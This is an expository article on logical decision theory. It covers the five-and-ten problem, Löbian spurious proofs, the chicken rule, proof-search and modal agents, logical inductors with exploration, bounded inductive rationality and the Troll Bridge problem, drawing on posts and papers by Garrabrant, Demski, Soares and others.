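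We can work out what the agent does if it tries the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 in that order for both bills and takes the five in a tie.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. Then PA proves that the ten pays 0, and the agent records 0 for the ten.
2. For the five it records either 5 or 0. It takes the five in both cases, by the higher payoff or by the tie-break.
3. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent doesn't take it. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
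4. The agent takes the five.

This agent has no fallback and uses the same list for both bills. It favours the five only in a tie, and no tie would arise if it recorded the true payoffs. So an agent that treats the two bills almost identically can be guaranteed to fail, at least if it has an oracle and knows its own search order. If the tie-break had favoured the ten, the same argument would have shown that the agent takes the ten.

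Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best choice for such agents in every universe of this type. Each list has to begin with the highest possible payoff, or with an imaginary infinite payoff if there is no highest one. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the ten, the agent would record the maximum payoff for the ten, which would favor taking it.

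### Complaints about the rule

Benson-Tilsen was nevertheless unhappy with the rule, and described an agent that follows it as deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program, since it has no other reason to do what the rule requires. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may guarantee the action only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive fraction.

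Another critic, writing on LessWrong, called the rule a hack that prevents one contradiction without explaining how to construct a counterfactual. The critic imagined an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. Brain scans show that the agent will picture 5, but if it took the ten, it would have pictured 10. Assuming that it takes the ten therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows, even without a prior proof that it won't take the ten.

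This example fails against an agent with an oracle. The two facts about the agent's mental images together imply that it doesn't take the ten, so the oracle would report a proof of that, and the agent would take the ten, making one of the "facts" false. The example may still work against an agent whose check stops before it reaches that conclusion. Either way, the broader complaint still holds, because the rule doesn't specify what makes a counterfactual correct. The rule can also cause a new failure, in a problem called the Troll Bridge.

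### Agents without an explicit rule

Slepnev later found a version without the chicken step. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", then takes the action from the sentence with the best outcome. In the comments, a participant said that the chicken rule "is gone now" and couldn't remember why anyone had needed it. A reply suggested that the 2011 agent needed the rule because it looked for only one payoff per action, so it mattered which one it found, whereas the new agent looks at all of them.

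The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through a simple case. With the five and the ten as the two actions, its program looks like this:

```
A():
    if PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10":
        return 10
    if PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10":
        return 5
    return 5
```

We can use modal logic to compute what this program does. Let a stand for "the agent takes the ten" and u for "the payoff is 10". The agent takes the ten exactly when a → u is provable, which we write as a ↔ □(a → u). The universe pays 10 exactly when the agent takes the ten, so u ↔ a. Substituting a for u in the first formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves the tautology a → a, so the agent takes the ten, even though its default is the five.

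This kind of calculation also works with more actions and outcomes. The tutorial describes a method that should let an ordinary program calculate what such an agent does, although nobody can run the agent itself. Slepnev added that, with some caveats, the construction also applies to programs that have no oracle and check proofs one at a time.

The agent may still find spurious proofs. In the program above, PA can prove that the agent takes the ten and therefore doesn't take the five, so it can also prove that taking the five would pay 10. This is false as a counterfactual, but it does no harm because the agent has already found a proof that taking the ten would pay 10. Slepnev wrote that spurious proofs never lead this kind of agent to a worse outcome. A commenter stated this more exactly, saying that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals at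 all. Another participant said that we need to eliminate "only the malignant ones".

If the first two tests are swapped, the agent checks the five first and takes it if PA proves that the five pays 10. But PA also proves that the five pays 5, so proving that it pays 10 amounts to proving that the agent doesn't take it. The agent therefore takes the five if and only if PA proves that it won't. This is the chicken rule for the five, although the program never states it. Several participants in the discussion recognised that the agent still plays chicken implicitly, which explains how the new version is consistent with Benson-Tilsen's theorem. A designer can leave out the explicit rule only because an agent that looks for the best outcome first will take an action if it finds a proof that it won't.

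Soares and Fallenstein use the same idea in the agent that searches through the outcomes from best to worst. In effect, this is a satisficer that starts with the highest goal and lowers it until it finds one it can achieve, so nobody has to choose a threshold. To explain why the agent is safe, they note that if PA proved it doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action or another that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Taking the ruled-out action would make PA's proof false, so the agent takes another, which really does lead to the best outcome. If PA rules out no action, every conditional the agent finds is genuine.

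This agent needs an oracle, but it is meant to define the best action, not to be run. A more serious limitation is that the agent needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and there may be no such proof when chance affects the result.

### Asking the question from outside

In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares asked for a procedure that takes a description of any environment and any agent in it and identifies the best action available to that agent, rather than asking how an agent should choose. Giving the procedure the agent's own description then recovers the proof-search agent.

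The procedure works for that agent but fails for much simpler ones. Consider an environment that gives 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low, and an agent whose program is just "return Low". The procedure begins with the outcome 3 and looks for an action that provably leads to it. PA can prove that this agent doesn't choose Medium, so it can also prove that if the agent chooses Medium, the outcome is 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium instead of High.

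So searching from the best outcome downwards doesn't give a correct theory of counterfactuals. It gets the right answer when an agent applies it to itself, because PA can't prove what that agent does without proving its own consistency. Soares said that a version using the stronger axioms of set theory would produce bad advice for an agent that uses PA, since the stronger theory can prove what that agent will do. He was not sure there is a meaningful answer to what would have happened if a program that always returns Low had returned High.

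### Replacing the agent with a constant

A more direct way to find the value of each bill is to replace the agent in the universe program with a number. With 5 in place of A(), the program returns 5, and with 10 it returns 10. The calculation uses no statement about the real agent's choice, so a proof about that choice can't corrupt the result, and the agent doesn't need a chicken rule or a particular search order. The agent now has a function from actions to results, like the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison.

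Benson-Tilsen mentions this option and agrees that it gives correct values whenever the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but does not adopt it because the research was about agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. Somebody who replaces the agent with a constant has to find every copy first.

In Newcomb's problem, the universe program calls A() twice, once to fill the second box and once to make the choice. If we replace both calls, taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000. If we replace only the call that makes the choice, the contents of the second box stay fixed, and taking both boxes appears to pay 1,000 more whatever the second box contains. An agent that calculates this way, as causal decision theory (CDT) does, takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Replacing only some of the calls therefore solves the five-and-ten problem but fails on a Newcomb-like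 one.

The two calls are easy to spot in Slepnev's program because they have the same name. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, or in deliberately obscure code. Some things also depend on the agent's choice without being copies of the agent, such as an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise, or one that acts on a rough model of what the agent will do. Proof search avoids this difficulty, because a proof of what follows from A() = a covers every part of the universe that provably depends on A(), however it is written. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, their best-first agent does not need to be told that the other player is a copy. It finds no proof that either action earns it 3, then proves that cooperating earns 2, and cooperates.

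It is also not always clear which copies to replace. A commenter on *A different angle on UDT* described a case with two instances of the same constant program. Changing only the first gives no payoff, changing only the second gives 3, and changing both gives 1. The commenter doubted that any of these answers is objectively correct, since the answer depends on which of the two instances one thinks "could" have been different.

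A constant also lacks the physical properties of the agent it replaces. Soares and Fallenstein make this point about causal models that represent an action as a single node. If an agent might overheat and some actions take more computation than others, a model that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the heat. Soares and Fallenstein think this kind of causal model could probably handle such cases, but it isn't obvious how. Flint's driverless car has the same difficulty, because how fast its program makes right turns affects how long each road takes.

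### Explicit self-pointers

A later proposal on LessWrong is meant to replace the agent's choice while keeping the rest of the agent. The universe program receives the agent as an input, and the agent receives a pointer to itself. To evaluate the ten, the agent makes a copy of itself that returns 10 in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before. It then looks for a proof of what the universe would pay this modified agent. It evaluates the five the same way.

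In the five-and-ten problem the two modified agents return 5 and 10, so the proofs are short and don't involve Löb's theorem. With this change, Demski and Garrabrant's program keeps its bias, so it still takes the five if it proves that the five pays more and takes the ten otherwise. But it can no longer prove this, so it takes the ten. The construction also handles several decisions in a row, because the modified copy passes a pointer to itself into later situations.

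A commenter agreed that this works but said it is essentially CDT, since setting the agent's output by hand is the intervention that CDT performs on a causal graph. It might therefore fail on the problems proof-based agents were meant to solve. One of these is the absent-minded driver, who has to make the same decision at two identical intersections and can't remember whether he has already passed one. The author replied that the aim was only to get very easy decisions right, and thought the notation could express other decision theories.

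The author had already identified one drawback. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the program's. The agent evaluates cooperation by considering a version of itself that always cooperates. The other program would defect against that version, because that version's cooperation doesn't depend on anything. The agent therefore expects defection whatever it does, and defects. By construction, it can't distinguish between choosing to cooperate and being a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though its opponent's move depends on that difference.

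## A probabilistic reasoner that never learns what the ten pays

An agent that estimates probabilities instead of searching for proofs doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it still has to value the bill it won't take. If it follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and is certain that it will take the five, the value of the ten is 0/0.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describe an agent called Eve who follows EDT and must choose between $1 and $100. If Eve is certain that she will take the $1, she can't represent taking the $100, so she takes the $1. The usual defence of EDT is that nobody is completely certain. A cosmic ray might strike Eve's brain and make her take the $100, so the probability of her taking it is tiny but positive, and she can divide by that probability to calculate the expected payoff of taking the $100.

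### Why a little uncertainty doesn't help

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this defence with the Cosmic Ray Problem. In it, there is a very small chance that a cosmic ray will make Eve do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she finds out this has happened, she has to go to hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up.

Suppose Eve almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her, and she has a net loss of $900 after the check-up. She takes the $1 for fear of this loss, and her fear is accurate because she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her.

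The opposite habit is just as stable. If Eve almost always takes the $100, then taking the $1 is the sign of a ray and would cost her $999, so she keeps taking the $100. Bayes' rule shows when the bad habit takes hold. Let r be the chance of a ray and s the chance that Eve takes the $100 for ordinary reasons. When both are small, the chance that a ray has hit her, given that she takes the $100, is about r/(r + s). The $1 looks better if 1,000 times this number is more than 99, which happens when s is less than about nine times r. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, Eve prefers the $1 only if she thinks s is below about nine in a million. She therefore avoids the bad habit if she is seriously unsure what she will choose, but not if her only doubt comes from the possibility of a malfunction.

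Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about hardware failures in general, because an agent considering an alternative should seldom be imagining a failure. They add that uncertainty about the situation doesn't help, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble when it reasons about that case.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the error to the information that conditioning adds. Learning that Eve took the $100 tells us something about what made her take it, but that has no bearing on what she would gain by taking it. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores this information. If you warned such an agent that it only ever takes the $100 when a ray has hit it, it would take the $100 anyway, making the warning false.

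The example assumes that Eve is nearly certain to take the $1. Garrabrant found an agent that gets into this state even though it learns from experience. The agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory can't describe an agent that is unsure what its own program will return. If the program returns 5, that fact follows from arithmetic, and even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires us to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever implies it, so an agent that knows its own program would have to be certain of its choice from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that haven't had time to work everything out.

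A logical inductor sets a price for each mathematical sentence and revises its prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A theorem prover slowly settles sentences in the background. Traders are programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and buy and sell shares at the day's prices. The prices qualify as a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says, roughly, that a trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

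This condition has many consequences. For example, if there is no quick way to calculate remote digits of π, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7", because a trader could profit from any other steady price. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition, but they called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because its good behaviour may take a very long time to appear. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using an inductor to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before anyone has a proof either way. An agent can make the same kind of estimate about its own program.

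The condition corrects a wrong price only if some trader can make money from the mistake.

### Bets that the market always cancels

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers a series of agents, one for each day. Each agent takes either the five, for a payoff of 0.5, or the ten, for a payoff of 1. It uses a logical inductor's prices for that day to compare its expected payoff given each choice, and takes the five only if the five's expected payoff is higher. We would like the agents to learn to take the ten, but Garrabrant shows that there is a logical inductor with which they end up taking the five.

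The construction uses conditional contracts. The buyer of a contract on the ten pays a price and receives the agent's payoff if the agent takes the ten. If the agent takes the five, the market cancels the contract and returns the money. Some markets among human forecasters cancel bets in the same way. A trader can make such a contract from ordinary shares. To bet on a sentence X conditional on C at a price p, the trader buys one share in "X and C" and sells p shares in C. If C is false, these shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If C is true, the trader owes p and holds a share that pays $1 if X is true.

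Garrabrant gives most of the starting money to one trader, here called the pessimist, that bets that the ten pays almost nothing. In a simplified version of this market, the pessimist has $990 and all the other traders together have $10.

*Round 1.* The pessimist offers contracts on the ten at 1 cent each. The other traders correctly expect the ten to pay $1, so they spend all $10 they have on 1,000 contracts. If the agent took the ten, the pessimist would lose 99 cents on each contract, or $990 in all, which it can just afford. The others have no money left to push the price up. Contracts on the five trade at the correct price of 50 cents. The agent compares 0.50 with 0.01 and takes the five. The contracts on the five pay what they cost, and the market cancels the 1,000 contracts on the ten and returns the $10.

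In round 2, the pessimist again has $990 and the others have $10. They make the same trades at the same prices, the agent takes the five, and the market cancels the same contracts.

Because the agent didn't take the ten in either round, the traders who valued it correctly earned nothing and the pessimist who undervalued it lost nothing. Every later round goes the same way, though taking the ten even once would bankrupt the pessimist. The price of 1 cent is a self-confirming estimate, a wrong estimate of an action's value that survives because it stops the agent from trying the action. The theorem prover doesn't correct it, because what it eventually proves is that the agent took the five and received 0.5. That confirms the price of the five but doesn't change the price of the ten.

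This argument doesn't rely on Löb's theorem or on the agent proving anything about itself. Garrabrant assumes that the market learns each day's choice and payoff before the next round of betting. If it doesn't, the trader can use the same trick on rounds spaced further apart.

### What the construction proves

The result depends on the pessimist's initial wealth. In the simplified market, the price of the ten, in dollars, equals the share of the money held by traders who value it correctly, which is 10/1,000. If those traders held more than half, the price would be above 50 cents, the agent would take the ten, and the pessimist would lose everything in the first round. Garrabrant claims only that some inductor leads the agent to take the five. The post doesn't show that a typical inductor, without such a wealthy pessimist, would do the same. By contrast, the proof-search agent whose fallback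 is the ten was certain to fail once its search was long enough.

In the comments, Slepnev pointed out that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, so the problem seemed to him to lie in the approximation rather than in what it approximates. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on logical inductors, agreed that ideas from provability can deal with this example. One can easily prove from the program's text that if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 1. If an inductor must give probability 1 to whatever the prover has already proved, and its probabilities must obey propositional logic, then it gives probability 0 to "the agent takes the ten and gets less than 1". As long as taking the ten has some positive probability, the expected payoff given the ten is 1, however rich the pessimist is.

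But Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration. The problem he cared about arises when an agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action yields and has to generalise from past cases. In that situation, the pessimist's bets don't contradict any theorem. He thought solving this problem would require new ideas.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether one trader with most of the wealth was representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider something like a worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but he called that a difficult question. His defence of the method is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often the failure would occur.

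William_S also proposed adding traders rich enough to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that the pessimist still wouldn't lose money, because it can lose only if the agent actually takes the ten. The market would assign some probability to that action, but if the agent never took it, the market would cancel every contract conditional on it.

### Taking the ten now and then

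Exploration makes the agent sometimes take the ten. Before comparing the payoffs, Garrabrant's exploring agent checks whether the inductor gives either action a probability below some small number ε, and if so, it takes that action. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule. The inductor can no longer stay nearly certain that the agent will take the five, because the agent would respond by taking the ten. Each time it takes the ten, the market settles the contracts and the pessimist loses money. If ε is 1 percent, the pessimist in the simplified market is expected to last about a hundred rounds. With exploration, the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction of about ε of the rounds, when it explores the five.

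The agent must be unable to foresee when it will explore. If it explored in every hundredth round, a trader could price the ten correctly in those rounds and bet against it in the other ninety-nine without ever having to pay. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that can tell it isn't about to explore can treat the present case as different from all the cases it has data on, so it has no reason to apply what it learned from them. The rule "if you are too sure of your action, take another" prevents this, because any confident forecast of the agent's action would make the agent act differently.

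An agent that explores by taking a bad action in a fraction ε of its many decisions may eventually do something disastrous. Exploration can also give the wrong answer, because it shows what an action leads to when nobody predicted it, and the result may be different when someone did.

Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a security guard job in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. An exploratory theft may well be profitable, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. An applicant who learns from such thefts will conclude that stealing is profitable, but an applicant who routinely steals won't get the job.

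Garrabrant made the point exact by changing the payoff. The agent now receives

U = (A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is the bill it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the five. It gets a little more for taking the ten and a great deal more for being predicted to take the five. Multiplied by 1,000, the payoffs are:

| Predicted chance of the five | Agent takes the five | Agent takes the ten |
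|---|---|---|
| 99% | 104 | 109 |
| 1% | 6 | 11 |

The prediction can't depend on whether the agent is about to explore, because the inductor can't predict exploration. So in either row, exploration shows that the ten pays 5 more. The agent learns to take the ten almost always and gets about 11, while an agent that almost always took the five would get about 104. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. With exploration, an agent that conditions on its actions, as EDT recommends, ends up treating the prediction as fixed, as CDT does.

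The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent doesn't expect the agent's occasional exploratory defections, so they earn the agent 3 instead of 2, and it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, leaving both with 1. Garrabrant notes that a predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove the difficulty, because an exploratory five would then bring the large reward.

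### Testing whatever promises more

The exploring agent tries the ten at random. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that try it because some hypothesis predicts a high reward. In each of a long series of decisions, such an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward. The theory doesn't assign values to the options the agent didn't choose.

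Oesterheld and colleagues leave those values out because they can be paradoxical. In one of their examples, the first option always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the first option, the second would have paid more, but if it takes the second, it gets nothing.

A hypothesis in this theory recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

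- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test that hypothesis by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

With payoffs of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, these conditions lead the agent to take the ten. One hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises a payoff of 1.

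1. An agent that had settled on the five, with an estimate of 0.5, would be rejecting this hypothesis in every round. It would therefore have to test it, which means taking the ten.
2. Every test pays 1, exactly as promised, so no shortfall ever builds up.
3. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some round onwards, its estimate is 1.
4. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward approaches 1. The fraction of rounds in which it takes the five shrinks to zero.

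Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. If the agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when taken, and can easily compute that amount, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. In their paradoxical example, the agent learns to take the sure 1/2. It may have to keep testing the hypothesis that the second option pays 1, but these tests become so rare that the average reward lost to them per round approaches zero, whereas an agent that explores at a fixed rate ε keeps losing reward to exploration.

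They also show how to build such an agent, using an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances. Each one's allowances add up without limit over time, but the amount given out per round shrinks to zero. Suppose the hypothesis for the ten has saved 0.6 and the best rival bids 0.5 for the five. The hypothesis for the ten wins, pays 0.6, receives 1, and can afford to bid its full promise from then on.

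Garrabrant's pessimist has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis with a low estimate of the ten can only bid low, which doesn't stop others from bidding more. A rich hypothesis could keep the ten from being tried by promising 1 for the five, but it would then pay 1 and receive a reward of 0.5 in every round. With 990 to spend, it would run out after about 2,000 rounds.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a payoff of 1 for it, and the agent would never test the hypothesis.

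The guarantee applies only in the long run, which can be very long. One scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the i-th hypothesis on the list an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The third hypothesis then takes about 50 rounds to accumulate the 0.5 it needs to match a rival's bid for the five, and the tenth takes about 3 × 10²¹. The setting also assumes that there is always another round, so it excludes tests that the agent doesn't survive.

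Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomising would also repair an agent that maximises expected payoff using a logical inductor, and they conjecture that one could build their own kind of agent from an inductor that randomises. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to *require* randomising. One common reason for requiring it is to minimise regret (the gap between what an agent gets and what the best option would have given it). In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25 if it always takes one option, and 0.25 with no regret if it always takes the other, so minimising regret would mean choosing the smaller reward.

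Their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is accurate, because taking one box then pays a million every time. Garrabrant's modified payoff doesn't meet this condition. An agent that usually takes the ten and tries the five without warning gets the small reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever learn to take the five.

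## The Troll Bridge: a failure that survives the repairs

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which agents protected by the chicken rule or by exploration still reject the better option, again because of Löb's theorem. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives the standard account.

An agent wants to cross a stream. It can wade, for a payoff of 0, or use a bridge, for a payoff of 10. A troll blows up the bridge, making the payoff −10, if and only if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

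For a proof-search agent, the bad reason is an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic (PA). An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so an agent relying on one would find a proof that the bridge is safe whether or not it was.

```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":
        return cross
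    return wade
```

Demski's agent looks for the best payoff it can prove for each action. Wading pays 0, so only a proof that crossing pays 10 can make it cross, and its program therefore reduces to the one above. This kind of agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem without an explicit chicken rule. We believe that PA is consistent, so we would say that crossing pays 10, but the agent wades.

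### How the agent proves that the bridge will blow up

Let C be the sentence A() = cross → U() = −10.

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given its program, PA must then prove that crossing pays 10.
3. PA can check that proof and trace what the agent does with it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. It follows that PA proves both that the payoff is −10 and that it is 10, so PA is inconsistent.
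4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
5. So if PA proves C, C is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves this implication.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
7. If PA also proved that crossing pays 10, the agent would cross and step 3 would give a contradiction. A consistent PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent wades.

In the five-and-ten problem, the false claim about the ten came with a proof that the agent wouldn't take it, and the chicken rule works by making such a proof impossible. In the Troll Bridge problem, a consistent PA already has no proof that the agent will wade. The agent wades only if PA fails to prove something, so by proving that the agent will wade, PA would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do. Adding an explicit chicken rule wouldn't help, because the rule would make the agent cross only if PA had proved that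 it would wade. PA would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

Demski doesn't blame this agent for wading, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on the agent's own logic being consistent. But he thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

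A commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. The derivation fails with a different default. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default, and that one can change the troll to match the new agent. The troll only has to punish whatever counts as a bad reason in that agent's design.

### An agent that could weigh the risk

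An agent that uses probabilities seems better placed, because it can think that PA is very probably consistent and take the chance. *Troll Bridge* describes such an agent. It follows evidential decision theory (EDT), and it "respects logic" in the sense that it gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. It decides as follows:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(wade) = 0, wade.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and wade if there is a tie.

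The first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they prevent the agent from dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line is the reason the agent crosses. Let C again be the sentence that crossing yields −10.

1. Suppose PA proves C. The agent then gives probability 0 to crossing and receiving anything other than −10.
2. If P(cross) is above 0, the expected payoff given crossing is therefore −10. That is worse than the 0 for wading, so the agent wades.
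3. So the agent can cross only if P(cross) = 0. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
4. So if PA proves C, C is true. PA can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.
5. The agent expects −10 from crossing, and wades.

The argument does not depend on the size of the loss. Step 2 requires only that an explosion be worse than wading, so the agent would still wade if an explosion were worse by only 0.000001. An agent that weighed that risk against a gain of 10 would cross unless it was more than 99.99999 percent sure of an explosion. Demski's agent has concluded that the bridge will certainly blow up if it crosses, so it wades no matter how unlikely it thinks it is to cross for a bad reason.

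Eve was in a similar position in the Cosmic Ray Problem, but serious doubt about what she would choose would have been enough to fix this. Such doubt doesn't fix it for the agent at the bridge, because the proof works for any positive P(cross).

Using probabilities does avoid Löb's theorem in some other problems. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies when agents keep their properties over time, explains that the theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason probabilistically avoid this obstacle. But in the Troll Bridge problem, the theorem still applies to a probabilistic agent because a proof fixes the agent's probabilities.

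### From the chicken rule to exploration

It seems that an agent could just cross a few times and see that the bridge holds. But an agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because crossing is a good idea, so Demski counts random exploration as another bad reason. He connects it to the chicken rule through a series of four rules:

- If you can prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability 0, take it.
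- If you give an action a probability below some small ε, take it.
- Take each action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules coincide if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly those sentences it can disprove. The third rule extends the second to actions that are merely very unlikely. The agent has little experience of such actions, so its estimates of them are probably poor. The third rule bankrupted Garrabrant's pessimist. The fourth rule replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness. The chicken rule lets the agent reason sensibly about every action, and exploration gives it some experience of each one.

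A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, a post about how agents might learn from actions that others can foresee, suggests that these rules all cut the logical links between the agent's choice and anything that predicts it. Some of those links would have been useful, such as the ones that let the troll or a partner in a prisoner's dilemma work out what the agent will do.

Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small fraction of rounds, it flips a coin to decide whether to cross. In the rest, it follows the same rules as before, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

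Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 in a particular round. The agent then won't cross for higher expected utility, so it crosses only if it is exploring or assigns crossing probability 0. It assigns probability 0 only if PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. Exploration can't correct the agent, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores by crossing.

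### The inductor that stops crossing

*Troll Bridge* also claims that the argument applies to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross deliberately for a long time, receiving 10 every time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Demski omits the derivation, saying that it is more complicated than the others.

He had sketched one earlier, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), for a related agent. That agent runs its inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy for using the prices from a longer run. The agent gets 5 for wading, 0 for crossing while exploring, and 10 for crossing at any other time.

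Suppose that when the agent chooses its policy for round n, its theorem prover already has a proof that crossing in that round yields 0. If n is large, the early prices should reflect this proof, and the agent should choose a policy of wading. It will then cross only when it explores, so crossing will yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the prover eventually finds such proofs. Running the early inductor for less time postpones the failure but doesn't prevent it. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

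In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought it through carefully. He suggested testing it on a market in which a trader with 90 percent of the initial money strongly favors crossing. Demski replied that if the inductor gives a sentence probability 1 as soon as the prover proves it, this trader will immediately lose its money. He would be surprised if an inductor that accepted proofs more gradually behaved very differently, but he could see how gradual acceptance might block the argument.

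A later analysis on LessWrong partly supports both of them. It found that an inductor that jumps to certainty probably stops crossing. An ordinary inductor also seems able to fail, because once a proof appears, betting on the proved sentence is a guaranteed profit, and some trader can bet enough to outweigh all the others. The analysis then changed the market so that the size of each trader's bets depends on its wealth. In this market, a rich enough trader that favours crossing can keep the price of crossing high even against a proof. The statement "if there is a proof that crossing is bad, crossing is bad" is then no longer guaranteed, so the Löbian argument can't start, and the agent keeps crossing. This result relies on an unproved conjecture about how likely a gambler with a small bankroll is to ever catch up with a richer opponent.

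The argument applies only to an agent that finds this proof and accepts the proofs it finds, though the agent doesn't have to know every consequence of its axioms. When a commenter pointed out that an agent that hasn't seen the proof might cross, Demski agreed that the argument has to concern proofs the agent can discover. He thought the bounded version of Löb's theorem could handle this case with some further assumptions. The argument doesn't apply to a reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs, which can keep crossing if it starts out rating crossing as good.

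Giving proofs less weight may get the agent across the bridge, but Demski calls this unprincipled in a 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. By the usual standards for beliefs, an agent that is slow to accept a proof lets others make a sure profit by betting against it, and those standards give no reason to make an exception at the bridge.

### Counterfactuals ranked by length of proof

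Eisenstat originally devised the problem to refute a conjecture by Garrabrant about which conditionals are genuine counterfactuals. According to the conjecture, if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "not X", then Y would really happen if X were true. This works well for the five-and-ten problem, because a spurious proof that relies on first proving that the agent won't take the ten can't be much shorter than the proof that it won't. Demski describes ranking by proof length as a generalisation of the chicken rule.

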